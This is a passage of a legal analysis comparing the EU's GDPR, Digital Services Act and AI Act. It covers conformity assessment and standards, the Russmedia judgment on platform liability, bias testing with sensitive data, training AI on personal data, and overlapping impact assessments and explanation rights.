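- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The people in charge must be able to understand, override and stop the system, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust it too much.
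- **Performance (Article 15).** The system must be suitably accurate, robust and secure against attack.

Before selling the system, the provider must check it against these requirements in a conformity assessment. For nearly all the listed uses, the provider does this itself. Systems that identify or classify people by bodily features need an outside inspector, known as a notified body, unless the provider has fully applied the relevant technical standards. AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's usual procedure. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark and keeps the paperwork for ten years. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

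The requirements are general, so a provider needs to know what "appropriate" accuracy means for, say, software that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are technical specifications meant to specify this. Under Article 40 (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*), a system that meets a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform to the requirements that the standard covers. The standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't use them has to show that its own solution is good enough. If the standards bodies don't deliver, or their standards deal poorly with fundamental rights, the Commission can write "common specifications" instead. Delays to the standards were among the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

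Since no EU country may add another test for the same risks, a small company in Valencia could assess its hiring software once and sell it throughout the EU. The AI Act ties rights to the market most closely here, because the procedure meant to protect job applicants also gives the company access to the whole market. But under Article 82, a national authority that finds that a compliant high-risk system still threatens people's rights must make the company address the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the authority's measures were justified.

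Companies have lighter duties for other systems. They must tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and must disclose deepfakes. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a machine-readable format.

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models because product laws are normally written for products with a particular purpose. Providers of these models must document how they trained and tested a model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a systemic risk.

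The Act presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must then test the model (including by trying to provoke unwanted behaviour), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The DSA's threshold for systemic risk is instead based on the number of users.

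Providers of these models can follow a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but recital 41 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, points out that a code gives no presumption of conformity.

The AI Act gives individuals comparatively few rights. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that removes unsafe products from sale, and the authority must take the complaint into account in its work. Someone seriously harmed by a decision that relied on a listed high-risk system can usually ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to compensation.

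### Who judges, who can enforce, and what counts as compliance

| | GDPR | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who first judges the risk to rights | The controller | The host for each post; the very large platform for its whole service | Legislators for bans and the high-risk list; the provider for each system |
| Who can correct that judgment | Data protection authorities and courts | Appeal bodies, national authorities, the Commission and courts | Market surveillance authorities and the AI Office; notified bodies in some cases |
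| What a person can enforce | Rights over their data, in court if necessary, with compensation | Reasons, an appeal and compensation for losses; no particular mitigation measure | An explanation of some decisions; otherwise only a complaint |
| What counts as compliance | Showing that each use of data meets the principles and has a lawful ground | Following the procedures; for very large platforms, also reasonable mitigation and an audit | Meeting the requirements, with a presumption for those who follow the standards |

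Under all three laws, companies make the first judgment, except where the AI Act bans a practice. The laws differ more in how easily an affected person can force someone else to review that judgment. Suppose software rejects a woman's job application because its training data contained few women. Under the GDPR, she can demand her data, contest a fully automated decision and go to court. Under the AI Act, she can ask the employer for an explanation and complain to an authority. The Act gives her no claim against the provider for using poor data, though she might have one under discrimination law or national liability law.

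Compliance is most predictable under the AI Act, where a provider that follows a harmonised standard has a fairly good idea of whether it complies before it sells anything. Under the GDPR, a company that relies on legitimate interest may learn years later that a court weighs the interests differently. Predictability is especially valuable to a small business without a legal department. The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance, for everyone, what a judge would otherwise decide on the facts of each case.

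### Can a product standard protect a right?

Critics of the AI Act think this approach suits rights badly. A laboratory can measure how much lead a toy contains and compare the result with a limit, but whether a hiring system discriminates unlawfully depends on the job, the applicants and the employer's reasons for using it. The provider may know none of these when it assesses the system. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes experience with conformity testing against fundamental rights as "extremely rare". It notes that the GDPR could build on years of practice under the 1995 directive, while the AI Act has no such history for most of the rights it covers.

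Acceptable risk is also a difficult idea to apply to rights. Engineers accept that a few lifts will fail and try to keep the number very small. Under the Charter, an interference with someone's rights needs a justification even if it happens to only one person in a million, but Article 9 does not require the provider to give one. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, so a well-built system could pass even if an employer uses it for a bad purpose.

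Companies that the AI Act is supposed to control may also have a large say in what it requires of them, because they help write the standards. In their study of the Act's uncertainties, Lewis and colleagues explain that this work is slow and highly technical, so most participants come from large multinational companies that can afford teams of experts. Charities, academics and small firms struggle to keep up. The European committee for AI standards can also adopt international ones, which further dilutes the influence of the weaker European participants.

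The standards bodies' guidelines keep them from addressing legal compliance in the main text of a standard. According to Lewis and colleagues, this restriction and doubts about the bodies' democratic legitimacy have confined rights and ethics to non-binding technical reports. The bodies also charge for copies of standards, though people should be able to find out what protection the law gives them without paying. In 2024 the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, but two international standards organisations have since brought a case that leaves the future of the funding model uncertain.

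In their Irish contribution, Lewis and colleagues go further, arguing that, except for privacy, the Act treats Charter rights merely as reasons for restricting trade, so authorities will have to balance every protective measure against the free movement of AI systems. This probably overstates the problem, since protecting rights is one of the Act's own purposes and the Charter ranks above the Act. Privacy also lacks the general priority they give it, because the legal basis for data protection supports only a small part of the Act. They are more convincing when they observe that the Act gives much of the power to interpret rights to bodies whose experience is in product regulation.

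A product law can prevent harm before it occurs, and this is the best reply to the critics. A rejected applicant seldom knows that an algorithm treated her differently, and she can't compare her result with those of thousands of others. Her right to sue is little use if she never suspects anything. The provider can make that comparison before the first application arrives, and correcting the system once protects everyone who later deals with it. The legislators had a similar concern about timing, and Article 7 of the AI Act forbids the Commission to treat harm to fundamental rights as easily reversible when it considers adding new uses to the high-risk list.

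Defenders can also point out that the AI Act adds to existing rights instead of replacing them. The applicant keeps her claims under the GDPR and discrimination law, and the logs and documentation may help an authority investigate her case. Lewis and colleagues themselves welcome the move from voluntary AI ethics to legally binding accountability. If self-assessment proves too weak, the Commission can require outside inspection for more of the listed uses without a new law.

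This reply is convincing for harms that a provider can measure in advance, such as a higher error rate for women or people with darker skin. It is much less convincing when the question is whether anyone should use the system at all, or whether an employer has a good enough reason to use it. People will still depend on bans, courts and the GDPR for those questions. The high-risk requirements do not apply yet, so nobody can say how well this division of labour works.

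## Where data protection and platform rules collide

The GDPR and the DSA already apply in full, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules. A social network or online marketplace must obey both, because much of what its users post is personal data. Neither law outranks the other. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, starts from this principle in *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026). It adopted the final version on 17 September 2026, after a consultation that drew 33 responses, more than half from companies and business associations. The guidelines come from the authorities that enforce the GDPR, but they do not bind the courts.

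The GDPR and the DSA have equal legal rank, which does little to resolve conflicts between them. The DSA applies "without prejudice" to the GDPR, and as Wünschelbaum points out in *Without Prejudice to What?*, that clause rules out the usual solution, in which the later and more specific law prevails. It leaves open how both laws can govern the same use of data. The hardest conflict is about timing. The DSA usually lets a host wait until it learns of illegal content before acting, but the GDPR requires a controller to be able to justify its use of personal data from the start. A platform that is a controller of the personal data in its users' posts may therefore have to act before anyone complains.

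### The Russmedia judgment

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian online marketplace owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it online.

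The woman sued. According to the Court of Justice's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000, but a second court reversed the award because it considered Russmedia a mere host. The second court was right under the usual logic of hosting immunity, because the company hadn't known about the advertisement and acted quickly once it did. The woman appealed again, and the Court of Appeal of Cluj asked the Court of Justice how the immunity relates to the GDPR.

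The Court of Justice ruled on 2 December 2025 that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with the person who posted it. It was enough that the company influenced the processing for its own purposes and helped decide how it was done. According to the Court's digest of the judgment (2026), Russmedia's terms of use let it copy, modify, translate and pass on anything its users published, without giving a reason, so it was not publishing only on their behalf. It also decided how advertisements appeared, for how long and under which headings. The judges did not think it mattered that Russmedia had no part in the lie. By accepting anonymous advertisements, the company had made it easier to publish someone's data without their consent.

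The data were also sensitive, because they concerned the woman's sex life. Lorna Woods, a law professor, notes in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025) that such a claim counts as sensitive data whether or not it is true. Publishing it therefore required her explicit consent or another exception in Article 9 of the GDPR.

The Court derived from this several duties for any marketplace that knows, or ought to know, that users are likely to post such advertisements. It must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another exception applies. It must also take security measures to stop other sites from copying the advertisements, although Woods reads this as a duty only to try.

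Hosting immunity did not protect Russmedia against the data protection claims. The case fell under the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, which contained the immunity before the DSA and excluded data protection from its scope. The Court held that the immunity "cannot interfere with the GDPR regime", but left it available for other claims. The woman had also sued over her honour and reputation, so a Romanian court could still find Russmedia immune from those claims.

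### Does the DSA change the answer?

The DSA kept the directive's immunity (Article 6) and ban on general monitoring (Article 8), but not the wording that excluded data protection. Woods thinks it unclear whether the Court would reach the same result under the DSA's "without prejudice" clause. It probably would, because an immunity that cancelled duties under the GDPR would plainly prejudice the GDPR. But Article 2(4) of the GDPR is itself "without prejudice" to the hosting rules, so each law gives priority to the other. In *Russmedia* the Court read that article as preserving the immunity only for matters outside data protection, and nothing in the DSA prevents it from doing so again.

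The ban on general monitoring is harder to reconcile with the judgment. The Court stated that the marketplace's duties could not count as general monitoring, but didn't explain why. Woods observes that a platform arguably has to scan everything to find the advertisements that contain sensitive data. Unlike copies of known child abuse images, sensitive data can take almost any form, so the search has no defined target.

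The two laws conflict here, and the Court avoided the conflict mainly by declaring that the checks were not general monitoring. The best defence of the Court is that a controller's measures need only be appropriate to the risk, so a marketplace could verify everyone who posts in its personal advertisements section and check its used furniture section lightly. But someone can also post a false claim about a neighbour under used furniture, and a person or a program has to look at an advertisement to find out what it contains.

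Woods also asks whether a platform that checks content in advance becomes too active to keep its immunity for other claims. Article 7 of the DSA answers this fairly well. A host does not lose the immunity solely because it searches for illegal content in good faith or takes measures that EU law requires. This wording covers checks under the GDPR.

The duties in the judgment concern sensitive data in advertisements and depend on the risk. Techdirt, a technology news site, therefore overstated their reach when it argued in *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025) that the judgment made it effectively impossible to run any website with user content in the EU. A commentary on LexBlog warns against drawing broad conclusions from a severe breach of privacy on one marketplace. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *CJEU's Russmedia decision*, questions whether small companies and sites with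 very many advertisements can carry out the checks at all.

One weakness of the narrow reading is that many social networks also have terms as broad as Russmedia's, allow anonymous accounts and decide how prominently posts appear. The Court did not say how many of these features make a platform a controller, and Woods thinks the reasoning could extend to ordinary posts. A network would then have to check whether someone who writes about a friend's illness has the friend's explicit consent. A cautious company would block much lawful speech about health, religion and sexuality, the kind of over-removal the DSA's procedures are supposed to discourage.

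### The immunity narrows further

There is little public record so far of national courts applying *Russmedia* itself. The EDPB's final guidelines include a section on marketplaces' duties for advertisements that contain personal data. The Court of Justice has narrowed the immunity in another way, which affects every kind of claim.

Hosting immunity protects a company whose role is "merely technical, automatic and passive". *When Hosting Becomes Doing* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026) describes two rulings that make this standard harder to meet. In June 2026, the Court held in joined cases about online pornography and a driving app that a host can lose the immunity if its algorithms determine which user information it broadcasts, because that can give it control over the information. In July it held that Google could not rely on the immunity for YouTube channels whose content it examines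 before sharing revenue with them. Both rulings concerned the old directive, but the DSA's immunity is largely the same.

A court in Frankfurt applied similar reasoning to Meta in September. Fake advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had used the logo of the business Finanzfluss and pictures of its founder to promote allegedly fraudulent investments. According to *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026), the judges found that Meta's advertising auction and its ranking of the feed amounted to control over the content.

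Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, objects that this sets an unrealistic standard and distracts from the fraudsters. She wants platforms to remain liable only for what they know about. Her objection is stronger for ordinary posts than for advertisements. A platform can check an advertiser before taking its money, but it cannot check everyone who writes a post, and any large feed needs some kind of ranking. FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, thinks the June ruling "quietly guts" the EU's counterpart to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for their users' content. FitzGerald also thinks the Court has not explained itself.

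Baneke and colleagues also see a tension within the DSA. A very large platform looks less passive the more carefully it assesses and adjusts its recommendation algorithms to reduce systemic risks. Article 7 protects platforms when they make changes that the DSA requires, but platforms also rank posts for commercial reasons, and a court may decide that this ranking gives them too much control to count as passive.

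### Searching for illegal content voluntarily

*Russmedia* made one kind of search mandatory. Other searches remain voluntary. Article 7 of the DSA protects the immunity of hosts that carry them out, but it does not exempt those hosts from the GDPR. In its summary of the EDPB's first draft, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) wrote that the DSA gives platforms no "free pass" to process personal data.

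The EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible lawful ground for these searches. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), its guidance on that ground, finalised in November 2026, sets three conditions. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The company must need the data, meaning no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. And the rights and interests of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. A marketplace looking for counterfeit watches would probably meet the first condition easily. Under the second, it would have to consider whether it could find the fakes from public listings without reading sellers' private messages. It must assess all three conditions and record its reasoning before the search begins.

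The position is less certain for sensitive data, because legitimate interest does not override the prohibition in Article 9. A search for hate speech will constantly turn up people's religion and ethnicity. One respondent to the consultation warned that applying Article 9 to data a platform meets incidentally could hinder the removal of illegal content. The EDPB's report on the consultation (2026) describes two changes in the platforms' favour. The final guidelines acknowledge that detecting illegal content often requires personal data, and they recognise content moderation as a substantial public interest. The EDPB made the second point about automated decisions, but Article 9 has a similarly worded exception for processing based on law. Article 7 of the DSA is a doubtful basis for that exception, because it permits searches but does not require them.

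The GDPR therefore limits voluntary searches without blocking them. It also protects the people who report illegal content to a platform. The EDPB holds that platforms should not have to identify them unless this is strictly necessary, though the final version adds that identification can help prevent abuse of the reporting system.

### Advertising

The GDPR and the DSA mostly reinforce each other on advertising. Under the GDPR alone, a social network could use someone's health data to choose advertisements if that person gave explicit consent. Article 26(3) of the DSA forbids platforms to show advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data, and the EDPB confirms that the ban applies even where the GDPR would allow the processing. The DSA uses the GDPR's definition of sensitive data, so when the Court of Justice interprets that definition broadly, as it did in *Russmedia*, the advertising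 ban also becomes broader.

Both laws also require openness, the GDPR when a company collects personal data and the DSA when a user sees an advertisement. The company must explain how it will use the data, and the platform must explain the advertisement, including the main reasons why that user is seeing it. Giving these reasons may involve processing personal data, so the final guidelines add that a legal obligation is the most suitable lawful ground for that processing. IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry, objected to the draft's suggestion that personalised advertising might sometimes count as an automated decision with serious effects, and the EDPB responded to such criticism with a footnote.

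This agreement between the laws has not yet changed the market much. The European Commission's *Study on "Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks"* (2026) found that the DSA had so far failed to clarify how well large platforms prevent their advertising systems from causing harm. It also found that much innovation in online advertising had conflicted with EU aims on privacy and safety.

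### Age checks

The DSA also bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty are minors, and requires platforms open to minors to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. A platform can do this better if it knows how old its users are, but finding out means collecting more data about everyone. The DSA states that these duties do not oblige a platform to process extra personal data to determine whether a user is a minor.

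The EDPB accepts that the DSA's duties towards minors can serve as a lawful ground for checking ages, provided the platform can show that the check is necessary and proportionate. But it says platforms should avoid methods that reveal exactly who a user is, and should not permanently store a user's age or age range on the basis of the DSA alone.

Respondents replied that a platform that is not allowed to store a child's age cannot adapt its settings as the child grows up. The EDPB partly accepted this, and its final guidelines acknowledge that another legal basis may justify storing the age. Platforms still face an awkward choice, because one that keeps no record may have to repeat the age check, which can be more intrusive than storing an age range once. The laws share the aim of protecting children but conflict over how much a platform should know about them. A method that tells the platform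 only that someone is over a certain age would ease the conflict considerably.

### Deceptive design and recommendations

Article 25 of the DSA prohibits dark patterns, which are interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. It does not apply to practices that the GDPR or the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices already covers. The GDPR therefore covers a button that tricks someone into sharing their contacts, and consumer law covers a misleading countdown on a sale. The DSA covers the remaining practices, such as a layout that steers people away from closing an account.

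This division avoids a direct conflict, but the boundary is hard to find in practice because one screen can push a user to spend money and give up data at the same time. The EDPB's first draft made the boundary even less clear with an example that risked covering designs that were not deceptive. The final version concentrates on designs that manipulate people into providing personal data. In November 2026 the Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would replace the directive on unfair commercial practices and is partly aimed at dark patterns.

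Recommender systems are an easier case. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer at least one way of ordering content that does not rely on profiling. The EDPB uses the GDPR to make that choice more meaningful. It says platforms should present the options equally, without nudging users towards profiling. While someone uses the non-profiling option, the platform should also stop collecting data to profile them for recommendations. Otherwise, it could keep building a profile for later use even after they had switched off the personalised feed.

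### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA gives approved researchers access to data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. A national authority approves the researchers, who must show, among other things, that they can keep the data secure and protect personal data. The platform can ask the authority to change a request if the platform does not have the data, or if access would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets.

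The GDPR still applies, although protecting users' privacy is not a separate reason on that list. Data showing who shared a false story about an election may reveal those people's political opinions, which are sensitive, and they never agreed to take part in a study. Some GDPR provisions make research easier. For example, one treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data. But researchers and platforms both need a lawful ground to process the data.

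Respondents to the consultation noticed that the EDPB's guidelines omit Article 40, and the EDPB has said it will address the subject separately. Until it does, a platform that wants to avoid outside scrutiny can cite uncertainty about privacy as a reason for caution. The delay matters because independent research is one of the few ways to test platforms' reports on their own risks.

### The Commission's review

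In *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), its review of the DSA, the European Commission compared the DSA with 54 other EU laws and concluded that in most cases they complement and reinforce one another. For instance, the DSA relies on other laws to define illegal content, and those laws can rely on the DSA's procedures for removing it.

The Commission conceded several overlaps:

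- Platforms may have to disclose similar information about their terms and rankings several times, in different formats and places.
- They may have to report the same removals under different laws and on different timetables.
- Rules on complaints and on reasons for removing content sometimes require parallel systems.
- Rules on dark patterns share an aim but differ in scope and enforcement.
- Small platforms that the DSA exempts from some duties face similar ones under other laws.

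The review also drew on surveys with 97 responses from companies, authorities and civil society groups. Online service providers reported that overlapping obligations took up 15–30% of their internal legal and IT resources. This is the companies' own estimate, and they have an interest in simpler rules. Authorities and civil society groups agreed with the companies that the relationship between the laws was complex. Overlaps with the GDPR were among those respondents mentioned most often.

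The Commission's main conclusion is fair about the laws' aims but less reassuring about their operation, because two laws with the same aim can still make a company do the same work twice. Most of the overlaps on the list are of this kind, and legislators could reduce them by merging reports and complaint systems without taking away anyone's rights. *Russmedia* presents a different problem, because less checking by platforms would reduce protection for people like the woman in Cluj, while more checking would burden businesses and lawful speech. The Commission published its review fifteen days before that judgment and must complete a fuller evaluation of the DSA by 17 November 2027.

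## Where the AI Act overlaps with the GDPR and the DSA

A platform that builds AI into its service may have to follow the AI Act as well as the GDPR and the DSA. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law and the DSA's liability rules intact, so the AI Act's duties apply in addition to those in the other two laws.

Suppose a professional network has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission has designated it as a very large platform. Employers post vacancies there, and members apply with their profiles. In January 2028, when the AI Act's rules for hiring software will be in force, the network launches a tool that ranks the applicants for each vacancy. The network developed the tool itself and trained it on past applications and records of whom employers hired. Employers see the ranking on the site and decide whom to interview.

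### What the network has to do

| | GDPR | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the law applies | The network decides why and how it uses applicants' data, so it is a controller | It is a designated very large platform | Hiring is a listed high-risk use, and the network is the provider |
| What it must assess | Risks to applicants, before it processes their data | Systemic risks, every year and before launching features with a critical impact | Risks throughout the tool's life, and conformity before launch |
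| Rules on data | A lawful ground, no more data than necessary, and no sensitive data without an exception | No advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data | Relevant and representative training data, checked for bias |
| What it must explain | How it uses the data, and the logic of fully automated decisions | The main criteria behind its rankings | The tool's accuracy, limits and risks, to employers |
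| What it must keep | Records of its processing | Documents behind each risk assessment, for three years | Automatic logs, and technical documentation for ten years |
| Who checks | Data protection authorities | An independent auditor and the Commission | The network itself, then market surveillance authorities |

Every employer that uses the tool also has duties. Under the AI Act it is a deployer and must follow the network's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the tool and tell applicants about it. Under the GDPR it is usually a controller of the data it uses to choose whom to hire. Even a bakery with 12 employees that fills one vacancy this way takes on both roles.

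The network's own assessments partly overlap. If the tool pushes applicants with foreign-sounding names down the list, the network has to treat this as a risk to the people whose data it processes under the GDPR, a negative effect on non-discrimination under the DSA, and a defect in its product under the AI Act. It can run one set of tests and use the results for all three. Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets providers combine the risk management it requires with procedures they already follow under other EU laws. The EDPB considers that a platform that identifies systemic risks under the DSA will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment. But the network must write up its results separately, for different authorities and on different timetables.

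Better coordination could reduce this repetition. It is harder to reconcile duties that can conflict, such as checking for bias while holding as little sensitive data as possible, or keeping logs while honouring requests to erase data.

### Checking for bias

The AI Act requires the network to examine its training data for bias. Article 9 of the GDPR treats data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, but not data on sex or age. The network can therefore compare how the tool ranks men and women, or older and younger applicants, without using sensitive data. It cannot easily tell whether the tool puts Muslim or disabled applicants at a disadvantage without sensitive information, most of which it has no other reason to hold. Deleting this information from the tool's inputs doesn't do much to prevent bias, because a model can pick up the same patterns from a surname,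 a postcode or a gap in employment.

The AI Act allows companies to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The original rule, in Article 10(5), covered only providers of high-risk systems and set demanding conditions. A provider had to establish that synthetic or anonymous data would not work, restrict access to the sensitive data, share it with nobody else, delete it after correcting the bias and record why it had been needed. Roccia notes in *A view from Brussels* that the 2026 amendments extended the permission to other AI systems, if the processing is "strictly necessary" and the company takes proper safeguards. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a think tank report, supports the wider rule on the ground that bias is not confined to high-risk uses.

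Lawyers disagree about whether this permission is enough under the GDPR. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) argue that Article 10(5) creates no independent legal basis for the processing. Recital 70 of the AI Act refers to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, but that exception needs an EU or national law that sets the conditions. In their view, a company may be expected to use sensitive data to correct bias under the AI Act while struggling to find permission under the GDPR.

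That reading is cautious, because the GDPR's exception requires a proportionate law with specific measures to protect people's rights, and an article with such a list of safeguards looks very much like one. Recital 63 of the AI Act also leaves open the possibility that some of the Act's provisions provide a legal ground for processing personal data. The network would still need one of the six lawful grounds, probably its legal obligation to check for bias. Until a court rules on this, however, a careful company may decide that checking for discrimination carries more legal risk than not checking.

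Even with permission, the network still has to get the data. It could ask applicants to volunteer it, but many would fear that an employer might see the answer, and those who agreed might not be typical. It could guess ethnicity from names, but then it would be creating sensitive data about people who never supplied any, and some guesses would be wrong.

### Training the model

The network also needs a lawful ground to train the tool on past applications. Asking millions of former applicants for consent is rarely practical, so companies mostly rely on legitimate interest. In December 2024, the EDPB responded to a request from Ireland's data protection authority with Opinion 28/2024, which accepted that legitimate interest can cover both developing and using an AI model if the company passes the usual three-part test. A pending amendment to the GDPR would write this use of legitimate interest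 into the law.

Under the opinion, a developer also cannot assume that a finished model contains no personal data just because it consists of numbers. The EDPB treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data by querying it, is insignificant. If the network's model fails that test and the network trained it unlawfully, employers may have a problem too, because the EDPB expects a company that deploys someone else's model to make appropriate checks on how it was developed. The bakery probably could not make such checks.

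In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its AI on what adult users had posted publicly on Facebook and Instagram. A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia had sought the order after Meta announced that it would use the posts unless users objected. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no milder method would have worked as well, and that users' rights did not outweigh that interest, partly because users could object or make their posts private.

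The Cologne ruling gives the network only limited support, because the judges made a summary assessment in urgent proceedings and relied heavily on the fact that the posts were public. Someone who applied for a job in 2022, by contrast, expected an employer to read the application, not a developer to train software on it.

The ruling is weakest on sensitive data. Drawing on the case law on search engines, the court thought that if a post mentioned another person's health or religion, the prohibition in Article 9 would take effect only once that person asked Meta to remove the data. Six months later, the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that a marketplace must check advertisements for sensitive data before publishing them. Training a model differs from publishing an advertisement, but *Russmedia* makes it harder to argue that a company may wait for a complaint.

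Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken a firmer line on private messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, it said that training AI on private communications breaches the GDPR. Several technology companies had planned to train models on messages that their AI agents could read, and the regulator obtained commitments that they would not. It was also concerned about the other people in those conversations, who probably wouldn't know that an agent could read the messages. On this view, the network could not train its tool on messages between applicants and recruiters, though a company could still challenge the regulator's position in court.

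Using data from other websites would bring further conditions. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, advise developers who scrape training data in bulk to define in advance what they will collect, leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping, filter out unneeded data and consider synthetic data instead. Developers need not individually inform every person whose data they collect if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The guidelines concern generative AI, but a data protection authority would probably ask similar questions about a ranking model.

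Compliance with the AI Act also affects the GDPR's balancing test. Graux and colleagues point out that a company can't plausibly claim an overriding interest in training an illegal system. But a tool can meet every requirement of the AI Act and still depend on data that its developer had no right to use.

Applicants keep their rights to see, correct and erase their data after a model has been trained on it. Graux and colleagues argue that neither law provides a workable way to exercise those rights over data dispersed through a model's parameters, and that the AI Act adds to the problem by requiring logs that may contain the same data. The logs are less of a problem than they suggest, because the GDPR's right to erasure does not cover data that a company needs to keep to meet a legal obligation. The parameters are a real difficulty, though more technical than legal. CERRE concludes that developers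 have to plan for erasure when they design a model, because they cannot leave it until afterwards.

### Two impact assessments

The GDPR and the AI Act both provide for assessments of risks to people, with similar names but different methods. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, a controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. Typical cases are large-scale use of sensitive data and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with serious effects. The network's tool clearly needs a DPIA. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, examines the risks and sets out measures against them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts.

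Article 27 of the AI Act introduces the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which covers all Charter rights and is carried out by the deployer before it first uses a high-risk system. The deployer describes how, how often and for how long it will use the system, which groups are likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It also explains how staff will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

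Few private companies have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bakery that uses an AI tool to hire a cook therefore needs no FRIA, while a public hospital that uses the same tool does. Sparing small firms is a reasonable aim, but the exemption does not depend on size. A private company with 50,000 employees needs no FRIA either, even though applicants to all three employers have the same rights at stake.

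The GDPR and the AI Act also define high risk differently. Under the GDPR, it depends on how likely and how severe the harm is in the particular case, while under the AI Act it follows mainly from a list of uses. Graux and colleagues note that a system can be high-risk under only one of the laws. This may matter less in practice. Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, told a conference in Dublin that anyone who needs a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act most likely needs a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR too, though the reverse isn't necessarily true.

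A DPIA must include an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, which is close to the Charter's own test for limiting a right. Article 27 does not list such an assessment among the contents of a FRIA. In its FRIA, the hospital has to describe how the tool could harm applicants and how it would respond, but it is not expressly required to consider whether it should rank people by software at all. It would have to consider that question in its DPIA, which focuses on its use of personal data.

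Article 27 of the AI Act allows a deployer to build its FRIA on a DPIA it has already done, and some practitioners have merged the two documents. With DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a 64-page form from Catalonia, users describe the project once and then decide separately whether each assessment is necessary. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026), which advises researchers on EU-funded projects, describes the FRIA as a sequence of planning and then identifying, analysing and managing risks. The Commission has drafted a questionnaire for deployers and invited comments on it (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

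Software updates make it hard to keep conformity assessments, data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) and fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) current. Graux and colleagues give the example of a provider that materially changes a recruitment system used by a public employer. The provider must revisit its conformity assessment, but they find it unclear whether the employer must also redo its DPIA and FRIA. If every employer does so, many of them repeat the same work and may reach different conclusions, but if only the provider reassesses the system, the employers' assessments go out of date. The GDPR and the AI Act both require an update when the risks or other relevant circumstances change, so the employer's duty is somewhat clearer than this example suggests. The employer's main difficulty is finding out when such a change has happened.

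### The right to an explanation

Suppose the tool ranks a woman 140th out of 150 applicants and she hears nothing more. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information" about the logic of a fully automated decision. Article 22 lets her refuse such a decision if it seriously affects her, unless it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand that a human review the decision. The network would argue that it doesn't make the decision, because employers choose whom to interview.

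The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and its general method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation of the score, because the lender would be unable to give one and the agency would have no duty to.

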